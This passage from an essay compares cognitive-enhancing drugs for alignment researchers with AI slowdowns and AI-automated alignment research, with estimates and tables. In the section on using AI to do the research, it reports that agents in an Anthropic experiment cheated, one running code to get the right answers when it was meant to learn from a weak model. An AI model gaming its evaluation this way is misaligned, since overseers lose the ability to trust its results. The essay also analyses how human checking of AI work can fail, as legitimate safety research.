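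A drug would have to arrive well before dangerous AI to help much, because people need time to use it. Suppose a retested drug makes alignment researchers 4% more productive from the start of 2029. If dangerous AI arrives at the start of 2040, each researcher will have done about five extra months of work, compared with two extra weeks if it arrives at the start of 2030.

### Whether a slowdown would give drugs time

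A long enough slowdown would change these odds, but AI companies have adopted only short ones. Anthropic, a leading AI company, delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this delay of at least six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

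Much of the other research continues in the meantime, so the delay sets AI progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the postponement.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that such waits achieve little because researchers keep using the slightly worse previous model. Amodei had hoped that slowing AI development might give "an extra year or two". He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks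 authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Proposals for international agreements are much more ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts research towards superintelligence. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

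| Slowdown | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Adopted by Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | 37 days to superintelligence |
| The same, for 60 days | Proposed | 126 days to superintelligence |
| American pause without China | Considered inadequate by Scher and colleagues | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up |
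| American and Chinese pause without global enforcement | Considered inadequate by Scher and colleagues | Probably a couple of years until another country catches up |
| The *AI 2040* deal | Proposed | 10 years |
| Global agreement by Scher and colleagues | Proposed | Potentially decades |

None of the measures Anthropic has adopted would give even a two-year trial much more time. A delay of a couple of years would help someone retesting an approved drug but make little difference to an 18-year project. If superintelligence were delayed to 2040, a drug that entered human trials in 2027 could be ready about three years before it, but one still in the laboratory would probably not be ready in time.

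Only the longest proposed halts to AI development would give a new drug enough time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Their plan would preserve access to current AI, so drug developers could keep using it during the halt. But a halt lasting decades would also leave time for germline engineering, which Benson-Tilsen expects to have a far larger effect than any drug.

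### Using AI to do the research instead

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the work to make later systems safe. This plan is clearly faster than relying on drugs. Patel reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic reports that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

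Those figures cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much AI helps with alignment. Anthropic published a more direct test in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, which resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the strong model's advantage over the weak one that remained after this training. Two human researchers had reached 23% in a week. The AI agents reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000.

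No drug is likely to produce an improvement like that, but the result has limits. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its commercial models, it found no significant improvement. The agents also found ways to cheat, though people noticed and excluded those results. On a coding task, one agent ran the code to get the right answers when it was supposed to learn from the weak model. The research problem also suited AI because a computer could score every attempt, whereas nobody has an automatic test for whether a superintelligence will stay safe once people can no longer switch it off.

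In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the solution during an intelligence explosion. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" and doubts they will produce a reliable solution within a year or two.

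If people have to check the AI's work, their speed starts to limit progress. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which people spend on checking. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. A drug that made the checkers 4% faster would save less than one more day.

The drug might be more useful if it made checkers more accurate. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are sound. If checkers approve 95% of the sound ones and catch 80% of the flawed ones, they will approve 95 sound solutions and 180 flawed ones.

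| Checking | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|
| One checker who catches 80% of flaws | 35% |
| One checker who catches 85% | 41% |
| Two independent checkers who each catch 80%, and must both approve | 71% |
| One checker who catches 99% | 91% |

Adding a second checker achieves more than modestly improving one person's accuracy, but it adds very little if both people miss the same flaws, as people trained in the same field may. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about such shared blind spots. A drug would have to help people notice errors that their colleagues also miss, and no trial has tested whether any drug does that.

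### The strongest remaining case for drugs

A drug could help people who already work on alignment, including those who have spent ten years learning the subject, and they could stop taking it if it made them worse, whereas brain implants require surgery. A child conceived by germline engineering in 2030 would probably not begin research until about 2050, and no one yet knows how to give the modified cell the right chemical marks for healthy development.

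Researchers hardly need a research programme to get small gains from existing drugs. Most already drink coffee, and those who want modafinil or methylphenidate can ask a doctor. A trial could show them which drug to choose and at what dose, but they could get much of the likely benefit without one.

The better argument is that a very large effect would be cheap to find if it existed. A trial with a few dozen people could detect a gain of 15 IQ points. If each trial cost $2 million, testing 20 compounds that had already passed early safety trials would cost $40 million. If the trials ran at the same time, the first results could arrive within about two years.

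Whether that is a good bet depends on the odds for each compound:

| Chance that one compound adds 15 points | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 33% |
| 1 in 200 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might accept a 10% chance at that price, but probably not a 0.2% chance. By the same calculation as before, a gain of 15 points would make a researcher about 19% more productive. From the start of 2029, that would add roughly ten weeks of work per researcher by 2030, or two years by 2040. AI developers could take the drug too, so part of the benefit would depend on a slowdown already being in force.

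The compounds should work in different ways, because 20 stimulants would probably all fail for the same reason. Candidates could include osavampator, the orexin drugs and ACD856. Companies own these, so the funder would need their cooperation. A company might fear that a side effect in a healthy volunteer would jeopardise the drug's approval for patients. A drug meant to increase plasticity would need a longer trial.
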